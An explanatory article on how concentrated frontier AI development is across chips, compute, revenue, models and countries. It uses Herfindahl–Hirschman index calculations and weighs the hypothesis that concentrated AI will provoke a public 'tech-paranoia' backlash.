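# Concentration of frontier AI development and the hypothesis of a "tech-paranoia" backlash

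## What the two claims say

A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, develop the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Critics make two claims about this. The concentration claim is that control by so few companies steers AI toward the interests of the people who own, fund or govern them, where those interests differ from the wider public's. The "tech-paranoia" backlash hypothesis is that AI developed in this way will destroy jobs and widen digital divides, and that the public will respond with broad hostility to technology. Researchers and journalists have studied this idea mostly under other names, such as "techlash", "AI populism" and "moral panic".

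### How companies build a frontier model

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a training process adjusts until the program performs well. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Precise definitions vary. The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit that AI developers fund. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that beats, on standard benchmarks or tests of dangerous capabilities, every model that has been in wide use for a year or more. Under this relative definition, a company can trail the leader by some months and still count as a frontier developer.

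California SB 53 (2025), the state's transparency law for frontier AI, uses a fixed threshold. It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, adaptable model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. This threshold is easier to check than a relative definition, but it will become outdated. As computing gets cheaper, models well behind the best will exceed it, and an efficient newcomer could match the leaders while staying below it. The lawmakers evidently saw this problem, since they told a state agency to review the definition every year. The relative definition works better for questions about who holds power over AI, because it tracks whoever is ahead.

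Building such a model takes a long supply chain, which Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti (2026) divide into five layers in *Global giants in the AI supply chain*. The first is compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Nvidia designs most of these chips, and firms such as TSMC in Taiwan, SK Hynix in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands provide other critical parts of the hardware chain. The second layer is infrastructure: data centres that house the chips, and cloud services, such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, that rent out computing over the internet. The third is training data and the tools for handling it. The fourth is the models themselves, which are built using the first three layers. The fifth is the applications people use, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

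A company can be strong in one layer and weak in another. Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Alibaba and Tencent work in most or all layers, while OpenAI and Anthropic build leading models but add computing capacity largely through partnerships and investment deals. Market concentration, where a few firms hold most of a market's sales, users or productive capacity, also differs from geographic concentration, where a few countries hold most of the firms, compute and skilled people. *The geography of AI firms* (Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) counts 1,246 AI-producing firms in 32 economies, so a country can have many AI companies and no frontier developer.

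### The four links

The concentration claim has a cautious form and a strong one. In *Unpacking the AI supply chain*, Gambacorta and Shreeti make the cautious claim that when a few firms dominate AI, they gain outsized influence over what gets invented next, which raises the risk that private incentives and social welfare diverge. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* makes the stronger claim that AI is "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". Evidence can raise or lower estimates of the risk in the cautious form, while the strong form leaves little room for the possibility that an industry is both concentrated and good for the public.

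An opinion article, Libertarian Guide's *The Coming Techlash Could Kill AI Innovation Before It Helps Anyone*, comes close to joining the two claims. It argues that developers have concentrated on tools that cut corporate costs, such as chatbots that replace customer service staff and code generators that reduce the need for junior programmers. The people whose jobs disappear get little in return, and the title gives the expected result. Taken apart, the argument has four links:

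1. First link: concentrated control steers AI toward narrow interests.
2. Second link: AI developed in this way causes job losses and widens digital divides.
3. Third link: job losses and digital divides make people hostile to AI.
4. Fourth link: that hostility spreads to technology in general and exceeds what the evidence of harm warrants.

The concentration claim depends only on the steering link, while the full story depends on all four links. If each link had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that the whole chain held would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent. A visible backlash would not prove the chain, since people may turn against AI for reasons unrelated to jobs or to who owns the laboratories.

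Steering toward narrow interests is hard to observe. When a company earns money from a product people want, its owners' aims and the public's coincide, so its success isn't evidence either way. Cases where the aims conflict and the owners win are more informative, such as when a developer shelves a useful but unprofitable tool or lobbies against oversight that most citizens support. Even these cases should be compared with developers under other kinds of ownership, because many small competing firms might chase the same profits. If universities, public laboratories and small companies with similar resources built similar products on similar terms, concentration would not explain the outcome. Frost and colleagues leave both possibilities open. They write that the giants can now set "the direction of innovation", and also that fierce competition among those giants is driving AI forward.

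For jobs, it is useful to compare occupations with high AI exposure, where AI could perform or speed up a large share of tasks, with similar occupations that have low exposure. The second link gains support if employment falls in the exposed group after employers adopt AI, and interest rates or a slump in one industry do not account for the fall. It loses support if employment in the two groups moves together. Employers' own explanations are weaker evidence. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* that companies already use AI to justify layoffs although nobody has established a direct link between AI use and productivity across professions. Because the claim is about AI "developed in this way", concentration must also be the cause of the job losses. It would not be if open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) from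 small developers displaced workers just as quickly.

### Three levels of digital divide

A digital divide is inequality, between or within countries, in access to digital technology, skill in using it, or benefit from it. Scholars took up the phrase in the late 1990s, according to *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), and at first used it to mean unequal access to computers and internet connections. A household with neither cannot use a chatbot.

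Later researchers added a second level, skill, after noticing that people with the same equipment used it for different things and with different success. For example, *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), a survey of Italian-speaking adults, found that half of those who used generative AI had received no training in it, and that purposeful, productive use was more common among people with training and skills.

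The third level is benefit. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015) named it in *The third-level digital divide* and found that people of higher social status benefited more from the internet because of what they achieved with it rather than how long they spent online. For example, two job seekers may send the same number of online applications, but the one with the better degree and contacts gets the interview.

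These gaps can move in opposite directions. A free chatbot might close the access gap in a country while the gap in benefit grows, because people who already have good jobs and schooling use it better. Supporting the second link requires evidence that gaps widen as AI spreads. A single survey can show that richer or better-educated people use AI more, but not that the gap is widening, and the gap may have carried over from the internet. Gaps that narrowed as AI spread would count against the link.

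### Hostile to what?

Reports of a "backlash" tend to group together several different attitudes. Someone can expect AI to cause harm and still use it every day, or oppose a particular project, such as a data centre next door, without having a view on AI. Distrust of companies is a judgement about who is in charge. The backlash hypothesis predicts hostility to technology as such, which means rejecting the tools no matter who makes them.

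Mickle (2026), in *From Indiana to Idaho, a Backlash Against A.I. Gathers Momentum*, opens with three cases that show how much objections to AI differ. None begins with a layoff or a lack of internet access. A pastor in Texas heard that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly wrecked a marriage, and saw a moral danger. A musician in Idaho learned that AI had used copyrighted music to make songs, so he and his wife started a group to call for legislation. Two farmers in Indiana learned that a data centre would be built 300 yards from their home, feared for the local aquifers, and campaigned to unseat the county officials who had backed it.

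Other observers emphasise how AI is introduced. The technology analyst Sara Watson told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that people object to AI appearing in their software updates and devices without their consent. An MIT Technology Review article, summarised by *Media Monitor* (2026), similarly concluded that people are frustrated more by companies' relentless promotion of AI than by the technology. It cited a Gallup poll in which 71 per cent of US adults said they would oppose a new AI data centre in their area, and a Pew finding that half of US adults now use a chatbot, more than double the share in 2023. The polls alone cannot establish that conclusion, since people may resent a tool they use at work, but they are hard to reconcile with a general revolt against technology.

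Even protesters' own words sometimes leave it unclear what they oppose. Luccioni and LaCroix describe posters at anti-AI protests that showed killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for chatbots' water use, all under the heading of AI. They explain this range by saying that "AI" has no single referent and can mean a statistical method, a chatbot, a data centre or an imagined superintelligence. A person who tells a pollster that she dislikes AI may have any of these in mind.

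Separating those attitudes makes the third link testable. If job losses and digital divides cause hostility to AI, people who lose work to it should grow more hostile than comparable people who do not, and so should participants in an experiment who are randomly chosen to be told about coming job losses. Equal hostility among people with secure jobs and good access would count against the link, as would a finding that other grievances explain most of the hostility. The Week's *Who's afraid of AI?* lists consumers angry about energy prices and parents afraid for their children's education and mental health alongside workers who fear for their jobs. According to MIT Technology Review, higher adoption goes with more negative views, and the Global South is more optimistic than the Global North. This seems to count against the part about divides, because one would expect the reverse if poor access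 caused hostility. Countries differ in many other ways, though, so the pattern is weak evidence about individuals.

Concentration might also anger people directly, even if nobody lost their job. *The populist backlash against A.I. is accelerating* (2026), a blog post, quotes a New York Times column on "A.I. populism" in which David Wallace-Wells wrote that many Americans see the biggest AI laboratories as new faces of oligarchy. In Social Europe's *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (2026), the economist Piergiuseppe Fortunato accepts that job displacement and inequality are real concerns but expects the deeper friction to come from a sense that distant companies now make the decisions.

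The first half of the fourth link is that hostility spreads from AI to technology in general. If it does, the same people would turn against things that have little to do with AI, such as online banking or smartphones, and perhaps give them up. Hostility limited to AI, its makers or their building sites would be evidence against the spread. City Journal's *The Techlash Is Silly* groups opposition to data centres with opposition to driverless taxis. Opposition to driverless taxis is not an early sign of spread, because the taxis run on AI and compete with human drivers, so resistance to them is still resistance to AI.

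### The trouble with "paranoia"

Paranoia, in both everyday and clinical use, is an unfounded conviction that others mean to do one harm. Calling the reaction to AI paranoid therefore assumes that the fear is unfounded and that its explanation lies in the minds of the fearful. Whether the fear is unfounded is the second half of the fourth link, and has to be settled with evidence. The label also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove. If a farmer objects to a data centre because her well has run dry, her protest is evidence against overreaction, but it would be counted as another case of "tech paranoia". Some survey researchers measure "technoparanoia" on a scale, but a high score does not by itself show that a fear is unfounded.

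"Techlash" is a less loaded term, because one can use it without deciding whether the public's anger was proportionate. Ben Green, introducing the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), defined it as growing public animosity toward major technology companies. The word describes the public and political turn against those companies from about 2017, and Oxford Dictionaries and the Financial Times each picked it as a word of the year for 2018. Green traces the animosity to news reports that Cambridge Analytica had taken information from millions of Facebook users without their permission, and that Google was helping the US Department of Defense to analyse drone footage. The word's meaning has since loosened, as City Journal's taxi example suggests. The blogger Leon Furze, in *AI and the Techlash*, argues that the real target is the system that produced the technology.

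"Technophobia" is an older and more personal term. It means fear, dislike or discomfort around advanced technology or complex devices, and people usually use it to mean an irrational fear. The word describes someone who panics at a new computer at work better than it describes a crowd at a planning meeting.

A moral panic is a collective reaction in which public outrage far exceeds the actual harm. In the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account, which Luccioni and LaCroix apply to AI, a fairly minor incident attracts sensational coverage, public figures condemn the culprits as a threat to society's values, experts offer diagnoses, and the authorities introduce controls that often outlast the alarm. The culprits are usually a marginal group. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the AI panic inverts this pattern because the heads of AI companies spread the alarm themselves, and warning that a product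 could end the world advertises its power. This can explain only part of the alarm, since respected researchers have issued similar warnings, as Luccioni and LaCroix note. More useful here is their view that the anxieties beneath the panic are "genuine and justified" but directed at the wrong object.

The related term "technopanic" can easily imply that an alarm is unjustified. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, define it by the intensity of public, political and academic responses to a technology. By that definition, a fully justified alarm would also be a technopanic, though few readers would understand the word that way.

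Testing whether the fear is excessive requires a measure of harm that does not depend on how frightened people are. Fear that stayed high where measured harm was low would support the claim of overreaction, as would beliefs that a data centre uses many times more water than its metered figure. Concern that rose and fell with local bills, noise or layoffs would count against the claim. Harms that have not happened yet cannot be measured, so calling the fear of them paranoid amounts to predicting that they will not happen.

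## How concentrated frontier AI development is

How concentrated frontier AI is in a few firms and countries depends on the measure. One company in Taiwan makes almost all leading AI chips, and two American companies earn about half of the world's generative AI revenue. But the five biggest frontier developers probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

### The Herfindahl–Hirschman index

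Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s<sub>1</sub>² + s<sub>2</sub>² + … + s<sub>n</sub>²

If four firms hold 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of a market, the squares of their shares are 1,600, 900, 400 and 100, and the index is the sum, 3,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so the leader has 40 per cent of the market but contributes more than half of the index. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of n equal firms scores 10,000/n. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, about 3.3 in this example.

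Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800, so the example market is well above the threshold. American authorities use the threshold mainly to judge mergers. If firms with shares a and b merge, the index rises by 2ab, because (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab. Under the guidelines, a merger is presumed to harm competition if it raises the index by more than 100 points and leaves it above 1,800. In the example, merging the two smallest firms would add 2 × 20 × 10 = 400 points.

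A high concentration score is not illegal, and it is not evidence about whose interests the firms serve. The score also depends heavily on how the analyst defines the market, which is a serious problem when measuring concentration in AI.

### Chips, data centres and cloud services

Advanced chip manufacturing is the most concentrated layer. Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, found that TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, which puts the Herfindahl-Hirschman concentration index for this step close to its maximum of 10,000. TSMC's U.S. expansion, which began operating in 2025, spreads the factories over more countries but leaves the number of manufacturers unchanged.

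Chip design has more competitors. Nvidia is the largest, but some of its biggest customers now design their own chips, including Google, whose TPUs are shipped by Broadcom. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, reports in its running list of findings, *Our latest work*, that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Those TPUs had the combined computing power of 2 million H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute), twice as much as in the previous quarter.

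Epoch AI estimates that the five largest "hyperscalers" (companies that run enormous data centres), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. It found that Google held the most, thanks to its TPUs. Together the five contribute at least about 1,000 points to the index, because equal holdings of 14.2 per cent each would contribute 5 × 14.2², or about 1,000, and unequal holdings would contribute more. The chip buyers are powerful too, since Nvidia's top four or five customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

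Chip ownership is a better guide to the AI cloud layer than the usual cloud revenue figures, which mix AI with ordinary storage and web hosting. It also matters directly to developers, because many rent their computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Some suppliers also compete with their customers. Google rents computing power to Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceX, which owns the developer SpaceXAI, rents capacity to both Anthropic and Google.

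### Which developers use the compute

In the same work, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users). These estimates are enough to calculate the index for one real AI market. The shares below are of the five developers' combined use.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Share (%) | Share squared |
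|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10.0 | 101 |
| **Total** | **6,127,000** | **100** | **2,219** |

An index of about 2,200 is above the 1,800 threshold, but any set of five firms would score at least 2,000, which is the score if all five are equal. Compute is therefore spread fairly evenly among the leaders. The estimates are also rough. DeepMind's figure could be from about 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products. At the top of that range, the index would be about 2,450.

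The result is very different if the market includes all of the world's AI compute. OpenAI used about 10 to 15 per cent of it, and the five together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. Their contribution to a worldwide index would then be at most a quarter of 2,219, or about 555 points. The rest of the compute is used for other work, such as recommending videos, choosing advertisements and serving the hyperscalers' cloud customers. Epoch expects the top developers' share to grow because they have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole.

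### Revenue, users and valuations

Revenue is more concentrated than compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI's at more than $40 billion in August. Every other company whose main business is building models was below $1 billion at last report. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in quarterly revenue only in the second quarter of 2026, with $11.5 billion against $6.7 billion, according to company documents that Forkast describes.

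Anthropic's revenue then rose to $17 billion in the third quarter, according to the stock-market filing cited in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Press reports cited in Forlini (2026), *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, put OpenAI's annualised revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's own target. A lead that changes hands within a year and a leader that loses momentum after one disappointing model are signs of real rivalry between the two, which an index based on one month's shares cannot measure.

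An annualised figure extends the revenue of a recent period, sometimes a single month, over a full year, and OpenAI does not disclose its exact method. When a customer buys access to a model through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the full price while OpenAI records only the part it receives, as You and Bye point out. This difference makes Anthropic's lead look larger than it is.

You and Bye cite an estimate of nearly $200 billion a year for the whole generative AI market, which would give Anthropic 32.5 per cent and OpenAI 20 per cent. Those shares add 1,056 and 400 points to the index. The other 47.5 per cent is hard to divide among firms because large companies such as Google and Microsoft rarely report their AI revenue separately. If thousands of small firms shared it, the index would stay near 1,460, but if a few large firms shared it and none was bigger than OpenAI, the index could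 reach about 2,310. The generative AI market could therefore fall on either side of 1,800.

The market is clearly concentrated if the large technology companies are left out. Anthropic and OpenAI receive 89 per cent of the revenue of 34 leading AI start-ups, according to an analysis by The Information, reported by The Decoder. Even if the two split that revenue equally, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would be about 3,960. But this definition of the market excludes Google, whose Gemini models compete directly with ChatGPT and Claude, so it is too narrow to show much about the choices customers have.

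Counting users gives a different picture of the market from counting sales. OpenAI serves around one billion people, according to Epoch AI, and Anthropic has roughly a twentieth as many users, according to The State of AI, a website on the industry. Anthropic earns more because it sells mainly to businesses, at high prices. The State of AI cites figures from Vercel, a company whose "gateway" passes software developers' requests on to many different models. In August 2026, Anthropic collected 65 per cent of the spending there but handled only 30 per cent of the tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. Its tokens cost about four times as much, on average, as everyone else's. For the same customers and period, Anthropic alone adds 4,225 points to the index if one counts spending and 900 if one counts tokens.

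Investors expect the leaders to stay large. Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 raised $81 billion and valued the company at about $1.5 trillion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*). By 4 December its shares had risen 45 per cent, which implies a value of roughly $2.2 trillion. OpenAI is still private and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the valuation it sought, according to Forlini.

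Market shares also don't show who controls each company. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters and is held by a company the seven co-founders set up. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, can choose a majority of the board. Members of the public who buy ordinary shares therefore get a claim on the profits but very little control. A market of ten such companies would have a low HHI, but a few dozen people would still make the decisions.

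### The United States, China and everyone else

The same formula works for countries, using national shares instead of firms' shares. The AI Index counts "notable" models, those that stand out for their influence or technical importance. *What the 2026 AI Index Reveals About the Global AI Landscape* (Data Party THU) reports that the 2025 count included 50 models from the United States, 31 from China, 5 from South Korea, and 1 each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom. The American share is 56.2 per cent and the Chinese share 34.8 per cent, which gives a concentration index of about 4,400, equivalent to 2.3 countries with equal shares. The Next Web (2026) reports 30 Chinese models instead of 31, which barely changes the result.

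Most of the concentration disappears when the same models are sorted by company. OpenAI released 19 of them, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Those four contribute about 850 points, and the total must be between roughly 900 and 1,200 if no other organisation released more than Anthropic. A count of models also gives a minor release the same weight as a world-leading one, and a company can increase its share by publishing many variants without becoming more powerful.

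Investment and revenue are much more one-sided. American AI companies attracted $285.9 billion of private investment in 2025 and Chinese ones $12.4 billion, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web. California alone took $218 billion. These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

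Official counts of data centres are a poor measure of compute because they give a modest server hall the same weight as a site built for training frontier models. The United States had the most data centres in 2025, with 5,427, followed by China. According to estimates in Epoch AI's list, Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's own chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

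AI researchers and developers are also concentrated in the United States. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* records more of them there than in any other country, but the number moving in has dropped 89 per cent since 2017, and most of that drop is recent.

Despite all these advantages, the American lead in model quality is surprisingly small. Stanford HAI noted that in March 2026 the top American model was only 2.7 per cent ahead of the top Chinese one. China has stayed close with far less private investment and fewer advanced chips, so shares of inputs exaggerate the gap between the two countries' models. The rest of the world is further behind, since the United States and China together produced about nine in ten of the notable models.

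### How the market definition changes the answer

Changing the definition changes the index more than almost any merger would. The table gives ranges and minimums because some shares have not been published.

| What one counts | Period | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Making of leading AI chips, by company | 2025 | near 10,000 |
| Notable models, by country | 2025 | about 4,400 |
| Revenue of 34 AI start-ups | 2026 | at least 3,960 |
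| Compute used by five frontier developers | December 2025 | about 2,200 |
| Revenue from all generative AI, by company | mid-2026 | 1,460 to 2,310 |
| AI compute owned worldwide, by company | end of 2025 | at least 1,000 |
| Notable models, by company | 2025 | 900 to 1,200 |

Some usage data even reverses the ranking of countries and puts China ahead. OpenRouter, another service that passes requests to many models, publishes how many tokens each one handles. The share of Chinese models there rose from around 20 per cent in June 2025 to 48 per cent a year later, according to figures cited by Evli, an asset manager. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, by the venture capital firm Wing VC, puts the share between 56 and 61 per cent, depending on whether one counts only models from vendors the firm could identify. But Wing VC warns that people who use ChatGPT, Gemini or the Chinese chatbot Doubao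 directly generate far more traffic than OpenRouter does. Developers who use a router are not typical customers, because they want a choice of models and are often looking for a cheap one.

Downloads are a natural measure of the use of open-weight models, since many users pay the developer nothing, but they are hard to interpret. A company may download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated test may download the same files every night. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, finds adoption of open models "brutally concentrated", even though they have many more developers than closed models do. It counts only four substantial providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its partners.

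The measures most relevant to the concentration claim are those closest to control over what gets built. These include developers' compute use and revenue, which determine who can afford the next frontier model. Both point to a small group of developers rather than a monopoly.

### How closely open-weight models follow

The best evidence against tight control of frontier AI is how quickly open-weight models catch up. Anyone can adapt such a model, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release. If a free model is nearly as good as the best paid one, the leading developers have limited power over customers, whatever their market share.

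Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. He took each major open-weight model's score on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

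The measured gap depends partly on the date chosen. It was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day as long as no better open model appeared. Averages are less sensitive to the date. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026 on its own index of capabilities, close to the three months it had reported in October 2025. The gap has therefore been fairly stable, with open models improving about as fast as closed ones.

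The gap between open-weight and closed models is wider in cybersecurity, where capable models could do serious damage. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry bases that estimate on a comparison of GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index, with earlier closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a similar result from its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's American counterpart, CAISI, judged one of those two models, GLM-5.2, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed US models. That judgment sounds harsher than AISI's but is compatible with it, because half a year is a long time in this field.

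The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. This is probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag, and three months is probably a low estimate for the unfamiliar work that businesses pay for.

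Many buyers evidently think a slightly higher-scoring model is worth paying more for. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four open, and that the best open model trailed the leader by three points at 60 per cent of the price. If buyers saw the two as interchangeable, they would have moved to the cheaper one, and Anthropic and OpenAI could not have kept most of the revenue. Some of that loyalty may, however, come from habit, trust or convenience.

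Open weights also don't change the other layers. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 1,100 gigabytes, the memory of 14 H100 chips, so most people who use the model will rent computing power from a cloud company. Ergo's developer is itself a hyperscaler. Smaller models avoid this dependence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. People who can wait a year can therefore have a capable model that no company can switch off or reprice.

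### The falling price of a given capability

Falling prices are the other main piece of contrary evidence. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $100 today would cost about $7.70 in a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year.

Estimates vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* reviews earlier research that found yearly falls of 10-fold to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. It also reviews a study in which the cost of a correct answer in mathematics fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of problems but only 3.2-fold on a harder set.

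Firms with secure market power seldom cut prices this fast, so the trend counts against the idea that a cartel of laboratories is holding back supply. It is weaker evidence about who will build the next frontier model, because the cost of staying at the frontier is rising even as the price of any fixed level of ability falls. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing power and the facilities around it between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A small company can now afford to use, or even match, the frontier models of two years ago, but it cannot spend $10 billion a quarter to develop more advanced ones.

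### What public rankings miss

Every capability ranking described so far covers only models that outsiders can test. Raschka acknowledges that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic had a model as good as Claude Fable 5.1 running internally 60 days before that model's release, Kimi's lag would be 153 days instead of 93, minus the time Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, held its model before publishing the weights. Accounting for private models therefore lengthens the gap only if closed developers wait longer to release their models than open ones do.

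A developer might also keep its strongest model private and use it to write code and design the next model. Its lead could then grow even as open models caught up with the best product on sale and the industry looked more competitive in the rankings. Revenue and user counts would not reflect that lead either, because an internal model has no customers.

Compute is the measure most likely to show when a developer has more AI capability than it sells. Epoch AI's estimates of compute use include research and training, which took up roughly half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If a developer's research compute grows much faster than its sales, outsiders have some reason to suspect such a gap. The suspicion is hard to confirm from outside, since a large research budget can also pay for experiments that fail.

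## Why frontier development concentrates and what could spread it

Frontier AI development is concentrated mainly because a developer has to spend billions before selling anything, and a company with many customers can spread that cost across all of them. Imitation, the strongest force against concentration, has produced many capable followers, but following the leaders costs far less than overtaking them. Antitrust inquiries and public computing programmes have so far made little difference at the frontier.

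### High fixed costs and economies of scale

*Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) set out the standard economic argument for concentration when OpenAI's GPT-4 was well ahead of its rivals and had, by one estimate, cost over $100 million to train. It argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several firms could. A Google engineer had just claimed in a leaked memo that the market had no significant barriers to entry. Vipra and Korinek disagreed about the frontier, but they expected intense competition among less capable models.

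An invented example shows how the argument works. Suppose a model costs F to develop and c to run for each unit sold, where a unit might be a month's subscription. A developer that sells q units has an average cost per unit of:

F/q + c

Suppose the development cost F is $1 billion and the running cost per unit c is $1. At 100 million units, each unit costs $11, of which $10 is development cost. At 1 billion units, the development cost per unit falls to $1 and the total to $2.

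This makes it very hard for a small entrant to compete. If the large developer charges $3 a unit, it makes a profit of $1 billion. An entrant that sells 100 million units at the same price takes in $300 million, spends $1.1 billion and loses $800 million. Each sale contributes $2 towards development costs, so the entrant needs to sell 500 million units to break even.

The same calculation gives the maximum number of firms that can survive. If customers buy 3 billion units in total at $3, at most six firms can break even. If F triples and nothing else changes, the limit falls to two, and if demand then triples as well, it returns to six. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, described these opposing effects and could not tell whether costs or demand would grow faster.

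Both have grown enormously since. The most expensive training run now costs about ten times as much as GPT-4's did, according to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025 and expected $4.5 billion in revenue that year, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute, just under half of its revenue, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Demand has therefore grown fast enough to support more than one frontier developer, at least for now.

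Economies of scope strengthen the effect. One model can write code, plan holidays and answer medical questions, so each new use spreads the development cost further.

The example assumes that running a model is cheap. If c were $10 instead of $1, the average cost would be $20 for the small firm and $11 for the large one, so the small firm would pay less than twice as much per unit instead of more than five times as much. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* notes that running costs have become more important because AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. But it also lists economies of scale in running models, so higher running costs may not help small firms much.

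### What happens when an entrant can imitate

Suppose an entrant can copy the leader's model for a tenth of F, or $100 million. At 100 million units, its average cost is $1 + $1 = $2, the same as that of a leader ten times its size. At a price of $3, it breaks even after only 50 million units. In general, an entrant matches the leader's average cost when its development cost and its sales are the same fraction of the leader's.

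A discount of this size is plausible, because most research spending goes on finding out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the share of three companies' research compute spending that went on the final training runs for released models. It was 9.6 per cent at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A follower that learns which methods succeeded can skip some of this work.

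If followers skip much of the experimentation that precedes final training runs, those runs should take up a larger share of their budgets. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. The two companies' research compute spending was about 3 to 4 per cent of OpenAI's, over slightly different periods. Neither company had matched OpenAI's best models, so these figures don't show what it would cost to do so.

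Cheap imitation can also weaken the incentive to lead. Once the leader has spent its $1 billion, selling at any price above $1 is better than losing the sale. A rival with an equally good model has the same incentive, so the price falls towards $1 and neither firm recovers its development costs. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra saw something close to it in November 2024, when 16 laboratories had surpassed the original GPT-4 and leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

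Leaders can escape this trap if customers pay extra for the months before a copy arrives. *How should AI be priced?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, uses an economic model to predict that customers with low-value uses will switch to cheap open models while those with high-value uses stay with premium ones. It also predicts that the closed developer will then cut its mid-range prices to keep the customers in between.

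*Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) extends this pattern into a scenario for 2030 in which a frontier training run costs $18 billion to $38 billion and a "good enough" model costs about $5 million. The projection depends on assumptions about chip and memory prices, and the two costs are for different products. In this scenario, thousands of developers would build models, but very few would build frontier ones.

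### Scarce inputs and loyal customers

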